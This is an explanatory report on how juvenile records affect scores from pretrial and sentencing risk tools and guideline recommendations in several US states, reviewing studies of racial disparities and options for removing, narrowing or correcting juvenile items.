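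One way to measure accuracy is to compare pairs of people, one arrested and one not, and count how often the arrested person had the higher score. A coin toss would pick the arrested person 50 percent of the time. For any arrest before the case ended, the arrested person had the higher score 70 percent of the time among white defendants and 60 percent among Black defendants. For missed court dates, the figures were 69 and 66 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

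| Risk level | Black defendants with any arrest | White defendants with any arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Moderate | 30.4% | 34.5% |
| High | 40.2% | 50.2% |

The same rating therefore corresponded to different arrest rates for Black and white defendants. High-risk Black defendants had a lower arrest rate than high-risk white defendants, while low-risk Black defendants had a higher rate than low-risk white defendants. This pattern occurs when a score is less informative for one group. If the score held no information for a group, that group's arrest rate would be the same at every risk level. The overall arrest rate for Black defendants was 29 percent, about the same as for white defendants, but their rates at each risk level were closer to that average.

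One explanation is that Black defendants' records contain more arrests that reveal little about them, like the 30 mistaken arrests in the invented example. Lowder and colleagues similarly suggested that, because police arrest Black people at younger ages, a criminal history may reflect involvement with the justice system more than a risk of misconduct.

The results for individual items give this explanation only limited support. In an earlier report on five of the counties, Lowder, Lawson and Foudray (2020) found that criminal history and unstable housing were among the items that differed most by race. A direct comparison in the larger sample, which included those counties, found a clear difference only for unemployment, which was a weaker sign of future arrest for Black defendants than for white ones. Only 209 Black defendants were rated high risk, so small differences between items would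 be hard to detect.

The tool's item on age at first arrest has a cut-off of 33, so it can't isolate the effect of a juvenile arrest. When the researchers analysed the groups separately, the item predicted arrests for white defendants but not for Black defendants. However, the direct comparison found no reliable difference in how well it predicted arrests for the two groups.

Researchers distinguish test bias, in which a score works differently for different groups, from disparate impact (Lawson, 2024), and the federal and Indiana results show why. The federal tool showed little test bias but gave Black people higher scores on average, which could lead to disparate impact. The Indiana tool showed test bias for arrests but no difference in average scores. An agency that checked for only one of these problems would have missed the problem in one of the tools.

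*Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race* (Hamilton, 2021) applied both checks to the PSA's scale for new arrests, along with a third for differences in accuracy and error rates. The data cover more than 200,000 defendants in two places that use the tool, one in Illinois where most defendants were Black and one in Kentucky where most were white. Using both populations reduces the risk of mistaking a local pattern for a general one. The Indiana study was weaker in this respect because four out of five defendants were white. But like every validation against arrests, Hamilton's study compares scores with what police later recorded. A PSA score could mean the same chance of arrest for both races even if scores still had the gap that Zilka and colleagues estimated for people with the same conduct.

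### Juvenile records by themselves

These studies examine either criminal history in general or whole risk scores, so none isolates how much of any racial gap in adults' scores comes from juvenile records.

Raphael and Rozo's figures for Californians born in the early 1990s show a racial gap of 26 percentage points in the share of people with a booked arrest before 18. If a tool added one point for having any such arrest, the average racial gap in scores from that item would be roughly 0.26 points. If booking rates after arrest were equal across racial groups, it would be roughly 0.16 points.

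These averages cover everyone born in those years, but a risk tool scores only people who come back to court as adults. Juvenile records are probably more common among those people in both groups, and the gap between the groups could be larger or smaller.

The estimate also covers only the input. To find out whether a juvenile record means the same thing for Black and white adults, researchers would need data from a source other than the police on what people with and without records did as teenagers and later. Without such data, a finding that juvenile records predict new arrests equally well for both races would be consistent with the first row of the table on police behaviour, in which the groups behave identically but one has twice as many records.

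## How much juvenile records change sentences and release decisions

A point for a juvenile record changes the outcome only if it moves the person's total score into a higher risk band, that band carries a different recommendation, and the recommendation changes the judge's decision. Suppose a bail tool gives one point to each of 1,000 defendants with a juvenile record, and 200 of them were one point short of a higher band. Only those 200 move up. If local policy recommends something stricter for 150 of them, and the judge decides differently in half of those cases, the point changes 75 of the 1,000 decisions.

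One point can matter a great deal for people close to a cut-off. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites research on Virginia's sentencing tool that found sharp differences in sentences among people whose scores fell near the cut-off for low risk.

A juvenile record affects sentences more directly under sentencing guidelines, because the category for a person's record helps set the recommended sentence. The most direct estimates of how much a juvenile record affects an adult's sentence come from guidelines in Pennsylvania and Maryland.

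### The cost of an adjudication in Pennsylvania

Galvin, Kurlychek and Kleiman (2024), in *The Collateral Cost of Juvenile Adjudications in Adult Sentencing Guideline Recommendations*, studied people sentenced from 2015 to 2019 in Pennsylvania's Courts of Common Pleas, the state's main trial courts. They estimated the sentence people could expect with their actual records and the sentence they could have expected if their juvenile adjudications had not counted. They call the difference the "collateral cost" of the adjudications.

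Suppose a man has one adult felony conviction and an adjudication for robbery at 16. The adjudication raises his prior record score. A statistical model can estimate how often people with that score and the same current offence go to jail or prison, and for how long. It can then repeat the estimate with the lower score he would have had without the adjudication. If the chance of incarceration is 60 percent with the adjudication and 45 percent without it, the adjudication raises his estimated chance by 15 percentage points.

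In the actual data, adjudications raised the probability of incarceration by 0.14, which was 23 percent of the total risk. Together these figures imply that about 61 of every 100 people with such a record went to jail or prison (0.14/0.23), and that about 47 would have if the adjudications had not counted. Adjudications also added three months to the length of incarceration. The effect was larger for people convicted of moderately to very serious crimes, although what Galvin and colleagues call structural factors mattered most at the most common offence levels.

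This kind of counterfactual treats a person whose points are dropped like someone who never had the adjudication. But a judge who still knew about the robbery at 16 might give it some weight, and then dropping the points would shorten sentences by less than three months.

The estimate also reflects older rules, under which juvenile adjudications lasted longer. In the seventh edition of the guidelines, as the Pennsylvania Code sets them out, adjudications for the most serious offences never expired. Others expired at 28, but only for people who had stayed crime-free since 18, with one minor misdemeanor allowed. A felony adjudication at 15 would therefore still have counted against a 46-year-old man who had a felony conviction at 20.

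The eighth edition of Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines lets more old offences expire, according to The Conversation's *Pennsylvania overhauled its sentencing guidelines to be more fair and consistent*. *Rewriting the Record*, a study of the reform, calls the change to the prior record score drastic and notes that sentencing commissions have generally shown no interest in such changes. On average, a juvenile adjudication in Pennsylvania probably adds less to a later sentence now than it did in 2019.

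### Who has a record, and what each record costs

Galvin and colleagues found that Black defendants were more likely to have a juvenile adjudication that counted against them, and that those who had one were penalized more for it. Both findings also held for men compared with women. An invented example shows how the two sources of disparity combine.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
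|---|---|---|---|
| Share with an adjudication that counts | 20% | 10% | |
| Months added for each person who has one | 4 | 2.5 | |
| Average months added across the whole group | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Average if 10% of each group had one | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average if each one added 2.5 months | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Twice as many Black defendants as white defendants have a juvenile adjudication, and among defendants who have one, Black defendants' sentences are 1.5 months longer. Measuring only one of these differences would miss part of the disparity.

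The racial difference in who has a juvenile record arises years before the adult case, when police make arrests and intake officers decide whom to divert, so a sentencing judge can't change it. The difference in how much a record adds to a sentence arises in the adult case, but it could occur even if judges didn't treat Black defendants more harshly. Juvenile adjudications add more when the current crime is more serious, so they would add more on average for a group with more convictions for serious crimes, even if judges ignored race. The same would happen if one group's adjudications were for offences that carry more points. Narrower counting rules, which the researchers also simulated, could reduce the added punishment for many defendants without making it equal across groups.

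### Longer sentences in Maryland

The University of Maryland study for the state's sentencing commission, *An Analysis of the Scoring of Juvenile Delinquency History* (Rennó Santos, Glazener and colleagues, 2018), examined 16,470 sentences that Maryland judges gave to people aged 18 to 22 between 2008 and 2012. Juvenile history could add up to 2 of the 9 points in the offender score. Two adjudications or one commitment (an order that places a youth with the state's juvenile agency for treatment or services) were enough for 1 point, and two commitments gave 2 points. The guidelines gave no juvenile points to anyone who was 23 or older or had been crime-free for five years.

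The average sentence was 50 months for people with no juvenile points, 82 months for those with 1 point and 99 months for those with 2. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for adult record, current offence, county, age, gender and race. After those adjustments, sentences were about 7 months longer for people with one adjudication than for people with none, about 6 months longer for those with two, and about 9 to 11 months longer for those with three or four. Seven months is about 12 percent of the group's average sentence of 59 months.

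Maryland's figures are higher than Pennsylvania's three months, but the two studies measured different things. The Maryland study covered only young adults, whose juvenile records were recent. It also compared different people with each other, so some of the seven months could reflect differences between them that the data did not capture.

In almost 20 percent of cases, the juvenile score on the sentencing worksheet did not match the juvenile agency's records. Scores that were too low outnumbered scores that were too high by two to one. This imbalance disappeared when the researchers counted only adjudications from the previous five years, which suggests that some staff were already leaving out older ones even though no rule required it.

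The points also depended on where a person grew up. Juvenile courts in Wicomico County committed 10.2 of every 1,000 young people aged 10 to 17, while those in Caroline County committed 0.6. A teenager in Wicomico was therefore far more likely to have a commitment that would count against him at 20.

Rennó Santos and colleagues then checked whether people with more juvenile points reoffended more. Black people with 2 points reoffended at a slightly lower rate than white people with 2 points. Among Black people, those with 2 points reoffended at nearly the same rate as those with 1, so the second point could raise their recommended sentence without indicating a higher risk.

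### Judges who ignored Pennsylvania's risk tool

A juvenile adjudication can also add points on Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, but the tool seems to have had little influence on judges. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties after the tool's launch in 2020. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision to order a presentence report, a fuller account of the defendant's background that the tool can recommend.

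Some judges already ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half thought the reports were unhelpful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two largest counties, the reports mostly contained things a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant might keep him in jail for weeks awaiting a minor sentence.

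Other judges didn't know where to find the tool's recommendation, which is a few words on a crowded form. One couldn't believe that the county used a risk tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The sentencing commission's staff told Pruss that the pandemic had derailed their plans to train judges.

Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and Pruss has taken part in campaigns against this kind of technology. But those who agreed probably knew more about risk tools than most judges do, so the others may have used the tool even less. The commission also found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool became available.

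With few exceptions, the same judges said they followed the sentencing guidelines. A felony adjudication at 16 could therefore lengthen a sentence through the prior record score even if it had almost no effect through the risk tool. Changing only the risk tool would do little to reduce the influence of juvenile records in Pennsylvania.

### How bail judges use scores

Bail judges have less time and may rely on scores more. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, where a bail hearing typically lasted about five minutes. One judge said that when he was in a hurry, he went straight to the score. Another sometimes cited the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed.

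Esthappan also cites a national survey in which 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with bail scores, and 79 percent said they always or often followed the recommendations. These answers don't show how many decisions the scores changed, since judges might have made the same decisions without them.

Judges departed from scores that seemed wrong to them. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. He had a high score because of his long criminal history, but she rejected the recommended strict conditions. She also rejected some low scores because they left out facts she considered important, including juvenile records, victims and weapons. In a hearing Esthappan watched, she detained a man with a low score who faced felony battery charges involving a high-capacity ammunition magazine.

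Judge Garcia complained that the score omitted juvenile records altogether, not that it gave them too few points. One judge's view is weak evidence of how common the complaint is. Many of the others had the opposite worry, that outdated criminal records inflated some scores and might stand in for race and poverty.

Judges also have a reason to be harsher than the score recommends. They told Esthappan that they feared seeing in the news that someone they had released had hurt another person, while nobody held them to account for detaining someone who would have done no harm. A judge who learns of a juvenile record that the score leaves out may therefore be more willing to use it to detain a low-scoring defendant than to release a high-scoring one whose juvenile record is clean. The interviews make this plausible, but Esthappan did not measure the judges' decisions.

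Judges can create a racial gap by departing from a tool's recommendations, even if its scores are fair. Research that Pruss cites found that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other people with the same score. But departures also protected some young people in Virginia, because the tool would have lengthened their sentences and judges often didn't follow it.

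### Racial disparities after courts adopted risk tools

*Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) reviewed 21 studies of whether risk tools had changed racial disparities in real decisions. All were from the United States, and 16 concerned decisions made before a case was resolved, such as bail. The table shows how the reviewers classified the results and rated the studies' quality.

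| Effect on racial disparities | Studies | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Reduced | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Increased | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The reviewers concluded that, on balance, the evidence favors using risk tools. One of the three studies in the last row found that a tool had lengthened sentences for white people on probation but not for Black people. The other two, from Kentucky and Virginia, found harsher outcomes for Black defendants, but both studies were rated weak.

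To tell whether a tool changed a disparity, researchers need to know how large the disparity was beforehand. Twelve of the 21 studies compared decisions before and after a tool was adopted, but only two of those were rated strong. One, from Texas, found that a bail tool reduced the disadvantage of non-white and Hispanic defendants, who had been 40 percent more likely than white defendants to stay in jail before trial. The other studied Indiana's bail tool, the one that predicted arrests less accurately for Black defendants. Release without money bail became more common for both races, but existing disparities did not change.

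The count of eight studies with reduced disparities is too high. In one, Albright's study of Kentucky, release without money bail increased for both races but more for white defendants, so the racial gap widened. The reviewers classified another Kentucky study with a similar result as showing no change. A third study, a simulation, also predicted larger gains for white defendants. Two more followed only minority defendants or only Black youths, so they could not measure a gap between groups. By the reviewers' own summaries, only three of the eight describe a narrower gap, and one of those is a simulation.

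The two Kentucky studies also explain the gap differently. Albright traced it to judges who overrode the tool's recommendations. Stevenson attributed it to differences between regions, which could arise if judges in mostly white areas used the tool more to release people. Better training on overrides might help if Albright's explanation is right, but it would do little under Stevenson's if each judge already treated both races alike.

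The ten findings of no change do not prove that scores are harmless, because even a biased score has no effect if judges never receive it or don't use it. UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* (2024), a brief based on the review, suggests that this probably happened with some tools.

Lawson and colleagues describe no study that isolates the effect of juvenile records on bail. Six of the 21 studies concerned the PSA, which gives no points for juvenile records, so they cannot show the effect of counting them. The closest study covered almost 150,000 defendants and found that racial disparities in recommendations to detain people before trial came mainly through criminal history, but it did not examine juvenile history separately. To isolate the effect of juvenile records, researchers could score the same defendants with and without the juvenile item,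 count how many moved to a different risk band, and then compare judges' decisions for otherwise similar people on either side of the cut-off.

### When a tool leaves the record out

A judge can sometimes consider a juvenile record that adds no points, as the rules in Pennsylvania and North Carolina allow. A prosecutor may also mention the record in court.

Maryland's data suggest that judges give weight to juvenile records even when those records add no points under the sentencing guidelines. Two recent adjudications added a point, but a single adjudication added none unless it led to a commitment. Yet people with one adjudication received about as much extra time as people with two. Rennó Santos and colleagues concluded that judges seemed to respond to the number of adjudications regardless of the scoring rules. Plea bargains might explain part of the pattern, since prosecutors can consider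 an old adjudication when negotiating a sentence.

The researchers advised Maryland to keep scoring juvenile history, partly for this reason. At the time, 17 of the 18 states with sentencing guidelines counted it, and seven of those gave an adjudication the same weight as an adult conviction. Under Maryland's rules, juvenile history no longer counted once a person turned 23. The researchers warned that without those rules, a judge might hold an adjudication at 15 against a 30-year-old.

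They were also concerned about the recommended ranges, which Maryland bases partly on the sentences judges give. If judges kept adding time for juvenile records that the worksheets no longer showed, the longer sentences would look like ordinary variation, and the commission might raise the top of the range for everyone, including people with no juvenile record.

Both warnings are predictions, and the study did not test what happens when a state stops counting juvenile records. Removing the points would still prevent the record from raising the recommendation a judge starts from. The change might have more effect at a bail hearing than at sentencing. In the courts Esthappan studied, bail judges had only the police account of the arrest until the hearing began, so a juvenile record left out of the score might never come up during the five-minute hearing.

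## Removing, narrowing or correcting the input

An agency that wants juvenile records to matter less can delete the juvenile item from its tool, count fewer records, or adjust the scores for unequal enforcement. Each remedy changes who gets a high score and could raise the scores of some people with no juvenile record.

### Removing the juvenile item

Deleting juvenile records from a tool doesn't remove all of their influence. People with juvenile records also tend to have more adult convictions, which most tools count, so they would still tend to score higher.

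| Juvenile record | Adult conviction | People | Arrested again | Estimated risk before removal | Estimated risk after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 200 | 100 | 50% | 42.5% |
| No | Yes | 200 | 70 | 35% | 42.5% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 30 | 30% | 17.5% |
| No | No | 500 | 75 | 15% | 17.5% |

When the tool uses both juvenile records and adult convictions, an adult conviction raises the estimated risk by 20 percentage points. When juvenile records are removed, it adds 25 points, because half of the people with an adult conviction also have a juvenile record, compared with a sixth of the people without one. Removing juvenile records can also increase the estimated risk from being young if younger defendants are more likely to have a juvenile record that staff can find.

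The 100 people with only a juvenile record gain the most from the change. The 200 people with an adult conviction and no juvenile record lose the most, since their estimate rises from 35 to 42.5 percent although they are no more dangerous than before. Funk and Polsby predicted that judges would make this mistake about first offenders.

The tool also becomes a little less accurate. In pairs of people where one was arrested again and the other was not, the rearrested person has the higher estimate 68 percent of the time before the removal and 65 percent after it (counting ties as half). A real tool with more inputs might lose less accuracy, because several of them could overlap with the juvenile record. It might lose almost none if the deleted points were uninformative, like the second juvenile point for Black defendants in Maryland.

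If a tool has both a juvenile record item and an item for age at first arrest, deleting only the juvenile record item would defeat the purpose, because an arrest at 15 would still affect the score through the age item.

Removing one kind of information also gives other kinds more influence. The Urban Institute's *Pretrial Risk Assessment in Connecticut* (2019), a review of that state's bail tool, cites research in which social items reduced racial disparities in scores, because criminal history was the main source of those disparities. Dropping items on jobs and schooling, which critics often object to, could make a tool depend even more on police records.

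An agency could delete the juvenile points without recalculating the others. Nobody's total would rise, but the agency would still have to decide whether to move the cut-offs between risk bands. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing reported on the effect of juvenile records on recidivism, and the risk tool that took effect in 2020 counts juvenile adjudications. The commission's later test of a different input, gender, shows why the cut-offs matter.

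Pennsylvania's tool gives men one point and women none. When the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing tested removing that point, scores of 5 to 9 were rated typical, lower scores low risk and higher scores high risk. The test also lowered both cut-offs by one, so men's ratings stayed the same. But a woman with 4 points moved from low risk to typical, and a woman with 9 moved from typical to high risk. The share of women rated low risk fell from 30.5 to 17.3 percent, and the share rated high risk rose from 7.9 to 14.0 percent.

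Removing the gender point reduced the share of women whom the tool classified correctly from 78 to 61 percent, but overall accuracy stayed the same because women made up only 20 percent of the sample. The commission kept the point. If it deleted the juvenile item and lowered the cut-offs to match, people with no juvenile record could move into a higher band, as the women did, and the overall accuracy figure might again not show it.

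Overall accuracy can mislead even when no group is small. When the Carnegie Mellon students split people into two groups by their score on the Pennsylvania tool, its predictions were correct for 68 percent of them. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for 66 percent. The commission argued for a second measure, which separates people by whether they later reoffended. Of those who did, 77 percent were in the higher-scoring group, and of those who didn't, 64 percent were in the lower-scoring group. Removing an input could change either of these figures a lot while barely changing overall accuracy.

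### Narrowing what counts

Most proposals for narrowing count only adjudications, count only serious offences, or let old records expire. The rules affect different people:

| Rule | 22-year-old arrested at 15 after a fight | 20-year-old adjudicated for robbery at 16 | 46-year-old adjudicated for burglary at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every juvenile arrest | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Adjudications only | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
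| Adjudications for serious violence only | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |
| All arrests, but only until age 25 | Counts | Counts | Does not count |

Counting only adjudications would remove the weakest evidence and spare many people, but the Black-white ratio among those still affected would be somewhat higher. Restricting the item to serious offences might also raise the ratio, because it would exclude drug cases, which have the lowest Black-white ratio in juvenile court. But robbery, which would still count, is the offence for which victims' descriptions agree best with arrests, so a narrower item could have a higher Black-white ratio and still be better evidence of what people did. An agency that looked only at the ratio might reject a rule that spared thousands of people, including most of the Black defendants with juvenile records.

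The wording of a rule can also change how prosecutors behave. The Pennsylvania Code's seventh-edition guidelines counted only the most serious adjudication from each juvenile disposition. If a court dealt with a boy's three burglaries together, only one could add points later. Some juvenile prosecutors described to The Appeal an incentive to file extra charges, which this kind of rule weakens.

Expiry rules are often conditional. In 2008, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing proposed that juvenile adjudications expire only for people who had since obeyed the law. The condition makes sense if the aim is to find people who have stopped offending. But as with sealing rules that exclude people with later convictions, unequal policing of adults could make Black people's juvenile records last longer. Expiry at a fixed age avoids this problem, though it also applies to people who never stopped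 offending.

### A test of Pennsylvania's prior record score

Narrowing the input reduces accuracy only slightly if the extra points it removes do little to predict future crime. Pennsylvania chose its prior record categories through professional judgment and policy discussion, not by analysing reoffending. *Prior Record Score, Disparate Impact, & Recidivism in Pennsylvania* (Chen, Gunathilake and colleagues, 2022) tested those categories for the sentencing commission. The Carnegie Mellon team used about 1.2 million convictions of 786,000 people from 2001 to 2019 and checked whether each person committed another crime within three years and was convicted of it. For people sent to jail or prison, the three years began at the end of the minimum term.

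Under the seventh edition, 15.7 percent of people with a score of 0 reoffended, compared with 21.0 percent of those with a score of 1. The rates for scores of 2 to 5 were all between about 22 and 24 percent. The rate for the special categories of repeat serious offenders was 20.4 percent, lower than for scores of 1 to 5. The guidelines recommended longer sentences at each step up, although most steps showed little or no increase in risk.

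The team also sorted the same people by a draft of the eighth edition, which gave more weight to the seriousness of earlier offences and less to their number. This simpler scale predicted reoffending somewhat better than the more detailed one. The reoffending rate rose from 15.1 percent for people with no record to 20.2 percent in the low category and 23.2 percent in the medium category, but fell to 21.9 percent in the high category.

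The top categories look safer than expected partly because it takes time to build up a long record, so people with high scores tend to be older, and older people reoffend less. The reoffending rate was 28.8 percent for people who offended at 18 to 20 and 16.9 percent for those 25 and over. That difference of 12 percentage points is larger than the one between any two scores. Chen and colleagues therefore recommended taking age into account and letting old offences lapse.

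This is reasonable but indirect evidence for expiry. Among people 25 and over, reoffending generally rose with the score, so their records had some predictive value. A direct test would compare people of the same age with equally serious records, some recent and some old.

The results for younger people are more relevant to juvenile records. A 19-year-old has had little time to collect adult convictions, so juvenile adjudications probably account for much of any score he has. Adults under 25 with some record reoffended more than those with none or almost none, but the rate followed no clear pattern at higher scores. Supporters of counting juvenile records say these records matter most at this age. The Pennsylvania figures give some support for counting them as a yes-or-no item, but not for using a scale that keeps adding points.

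The draft categories also distinguished levels of risk less well among Black defendants. From the low to the medium category, the reoffending rate rose by 4.0 percentage points for white defendants and by 0.8 for Black defendants. A Black defendant who moved from low to medium could therefore get a longer recommended sentence with almost no difference in measured risk. Black defendants were younger on average, which may explain part of the disparity. The team also noted that differences in the likelihood of arrest could affect the figures.

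The commission also did not receive every conviction, and some cases from Philadelphia were missing from the data. When the team applied the draft rules, a few people with high scores under the old edition fell into the category for people with no record. Either the draft ignored their earlier offences or the data lacked them.

Better categories would not change another disparity. Among people with seventh-edition scores of 0 to 3, the average sentence for Black defendants was almost twice as long as for white defendants with the same score. Part of that difference reflects more serious current offences, but in the lower ranges, where most cases fall, gaps remained among people with the same score and equally serious offences.

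Galvin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about juvenile adjudications. The alternative policies they simulated reduced the added punishment but left a gap between groups. If adjudications added an average of 0.8 months to the sentences of all Black defendants and 0.25 months to those of all white defendants, halving both figures would cut the gap from 0.55 months to about 0.28, but the average increase for Black defendants would still be 3.2 times that for white defendants. Only removing adjudications completely would reduce the punishment added by the guidelines to zero for both groups.

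### Correcting for unequal enforcement

Removing or narrowing juvenile record data discards information, whereas designers who correct the data try to keep that information and adjust for how police collected it. Designers can also change the outcome the tool predicts, or use race to calculate the score or set the cut-offs.

Changing the outcome a tool predicts is legally simpler. A tool that predicts arrests for violent crime depends less on officers' discretion than one that predicts any arrest. But violent crime is much rarer, so a larger share of the people rated high risk will be false positives. Pennsylvania's commission dropped a separate scale for crimes against a person for this reason. Slightly less than 5 percent of people committed such a crime again, so even if a tool could find a group with four times that risk, about 80 percent of the group would not commit one.

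Researchers disagree about whether making these tools fairer can make them less accurate. Berk (2019), in *Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risk Assessments*, argued that it usually can, because a tool designed to be as accurate as possible may make more mistakes once designers add any other goal, such as equal error rates. Berk illustrated this with data on juvenile offenders and showed that kinds of fairness can also conflict with each other. For example, producing equal results for two groups may require treating people with the same record differently. Berk argued that statisticians can measure these conflicts, but that legislatures and courts have to choose between the goals.

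Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that the supposed loss of accuracy comes from testing tools against arrests instead of crimes. If police arrest one group more readily, a fairer tool may predict arrests less well but crimes just as well or better. The invented groups A and B show how this could happen. A had 60 people with a juvenile record and B had 30. In both groups, half of these people offended as adults, but police caught 60 percent of those offenders in A and 30 percent in B.

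Suppose the agency has 60 places in a supervision programme and wants to fill them with people who will offend. The table assumes that the programme doesn't change anyone's behaviour. The only change in the last column is that police catch every offender, so the difference in arrests reflects a real difference in conduct.

| How the agency fills the places | From A | From B | Later arrested | Actual offenders | Actual offenders if police catch everyone |
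|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest arrest rate first | 60 | 0 | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| By lot among everyone with a record | 40 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 30 | 30 | 13.5 | 30 | 13.5 |

Taking equal numbers from each group makes the programme a quarter less accurate if accuracy is measured by arrests, but does not reduce its accuracy if it is measured by actual offending. By the second measure, it also equalises the false positive rates, because each group then has 15 people in the programme who would not have offended. But if arrests accurately reflect offending, the programme misses 4.5 offenders it could have reached.

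An agency with only arrest data can't tell which situation it is in. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. This weakens the usual claim that making a tool fairer reduces its accuracy by a known amount, but it weakens their own reply just as much. They can show that a fairer tool might lose no accuracy, and might even predict violent crime better, but not that it does. For offences such as robbery, where arrests match victims' descriptions fairly well, a loss in measured accuracy is more likely to be real.

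Their other argument needs no assumption about hidden crime. They cite computer science research showing that designers can almost always build several models with the same accuracy. If two versions of a tool predict arrests equally well and one produces a smaller racial gap, the agency can choose that one with no measured loss of accuracy. Agencies therefore have good reason to test several versions of a juvenile item before dropping it or keeping it unchanged.

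The first row of the table also shows that using race can make matters worse. An agency that calibrated its scores to each group's arrest rate would give every place to A. A correction helps only if the designers know how much arrest rates differ from actual offending rates, and estimates of this difference are rough and vary by offence.

The legal objection is that scores or cut-offs that depend on race would treat two people with identical records differently because of their race. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires a government that does this to show that it has a compelling reason and that no less sweeping method would work. Courts rarely accept such a justification. They apply a less demanding test to distinctions by sex, but Pennsylvania's point for men still drew constitutional objections at the commission's hearings. Filling the places by lot, as in the second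 row, would avoid the problem because it ignores race. Using race only to test a tool, and not as part of anyone's score, would also avoid it.

An agency can also keep the score as it is and change how it uses it. The Urban Institute describes an analysis of New York City data in which predictions were about equally accurate for white, Black and Hispanic defendants, but the false positives were disproportionately Black. Combining the risk score with the seriousness of the charge gave the most equitable detention results, though not necessarily the fewest detentions. Under such a rule, the 22-year-old's arrest at 15 could raise his score without landing him in jail on a shoplifting charge.

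### Washington State and the federal guidelines

Washington's 2023 law combines removal with narrowing. It excludes juvenile adjudications from the offender score used in sentencing, except those for first- or second-degree murder and for sex offences that are class A felonies, the most serious class. An adjudication for robbery at 16, for example, does not add to the score.

The state generally sentences people under the law in force when they committed the crime, so someone sentenced in 2025 for a burglary in 2022 could still receive the old juvenile points. A person with the same history who committed the same crime a year later can get a different recommended sentence. The bill that died in March 2026 would have extended the change to people already serving longer sentences.

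In 2024, the US Sentencing Commission kept the points for juvenile sentences but revised its policy statement on age. The revised statement allowed judges to go below the recommended range because of a defendant's youth at the time of the current offence or earlier ones. A year later, a wider revision removed most provisions of this kind from the guidelines, but judges can still take youth into account under the general federal sentencing law.

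That choice also affects scores on the federal prison tool PATTERN. A juvenile sentence now worth 2 points adds 8 points to the general PATTERN score of a man with no other criminal history. It would have added none if the commission had capped each juvenile sentence at 1 point, as its first option proposed. If a judge gives him a shorter sentence because he was young, his criminal history points stay the same, and so does his PATTERN score.

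### Disparate-impact claims since 2025

A defendant cannot prove that a juvenile item is illegal just by showing that it gives Black people more points. Since 1976, the Supreme Court has required proof of discriminatory intent to find that a race-neutral rule violates equal protection. An agency that adopted the item because it predicted arrests could usually defend it on that ground.

Another route was Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, as many courts and probation departments do. Justice Department regulations extended the ban to unintended disparate impact. But in 2001 the Supreme Court held that private parties could not sue under those regulations, which left only the federal government to enforce them.

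The government has since given up most of that role. In April 2025, an executive order called Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and began repealing the Title VI rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its regulations. Title VI still bars intentional discrimination, but it is now of little use against a point scale that does not include race as a factor.

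None of this prevents a state from setting a stricter standard for its own tools. California's law on validating bail tools still requires agencies to look for disparate effects. The Pennsylvania Code required the state's sentencing commission to publish the racial impact of its risk tool after the first year of use. These duties can produce the evidence a legislature would need to change the tool, though they don't make a disparity unlawful.

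### Checks an agency can run on its own tool

The Urban Institute recommended a series of checks for Connecticut's bail tool that would work equally well for a juvenile item. They require only the agency's own scores, court records and arrest data:

1. Count how many people of each race receive points from each item, and compare their total scores.
2. Build a second version without the suspect item and test both on the same people.
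3. Measure how well each version separates people who fail from people who succeed, for each race.
4. Compare the errors, to see whether the tool overestimates risk for one group and underestimates it for another.
5. Publish the decisions judges actually make, by race and risk level.

For a juvenile item, the second check should test complete removal as well as narrower versions, such as counting only adjudications, counting only serious offences, or no longer counting the record once the person turns 25. The agency should also list the people who change risk bands under each version. Two versions might be equally accurate overall, yet one might move hundreds of people with clean juvenile records into a higher band.

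Comparing scores only at a single cut-off can miss a disparity. Connecticut's tool gives negative points for risk, and staff generally recommend money bail for people whose total is below zero. After the state recalibrated the tool in 2015, similar shares of white, Black and Hispanic defendants scored below zero. But the state's bond guidelines used the whole range of scores to recommend a bail amount. Among defendants below zero, if Black defendants had lower totals than white defendants, they could have faced higher bail.

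The choice of defendants also affects a test's results. Connecticut's 2015 study covered only defendants released on a promise to appear, because money bail and other conditions can affect whether people return to court. The Urban Institute wanted results for everyone released, since those are the people the policy affects. Neither group includes defendants whom judges kept in jail, so an agency would still have the least information about the people its tool had rated most dangerous.

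An agency should repeat the checks with more than one outcome. If a juvenile record predicts any new arrest but not a new conviction or an arrest for violence, it may mostly reflect how often police stop someone. If it predicts all three outcomes about equally well for each race, the agency has a stronger case for keeping some version of it, although that wouldn't rule out unequal enforcement.
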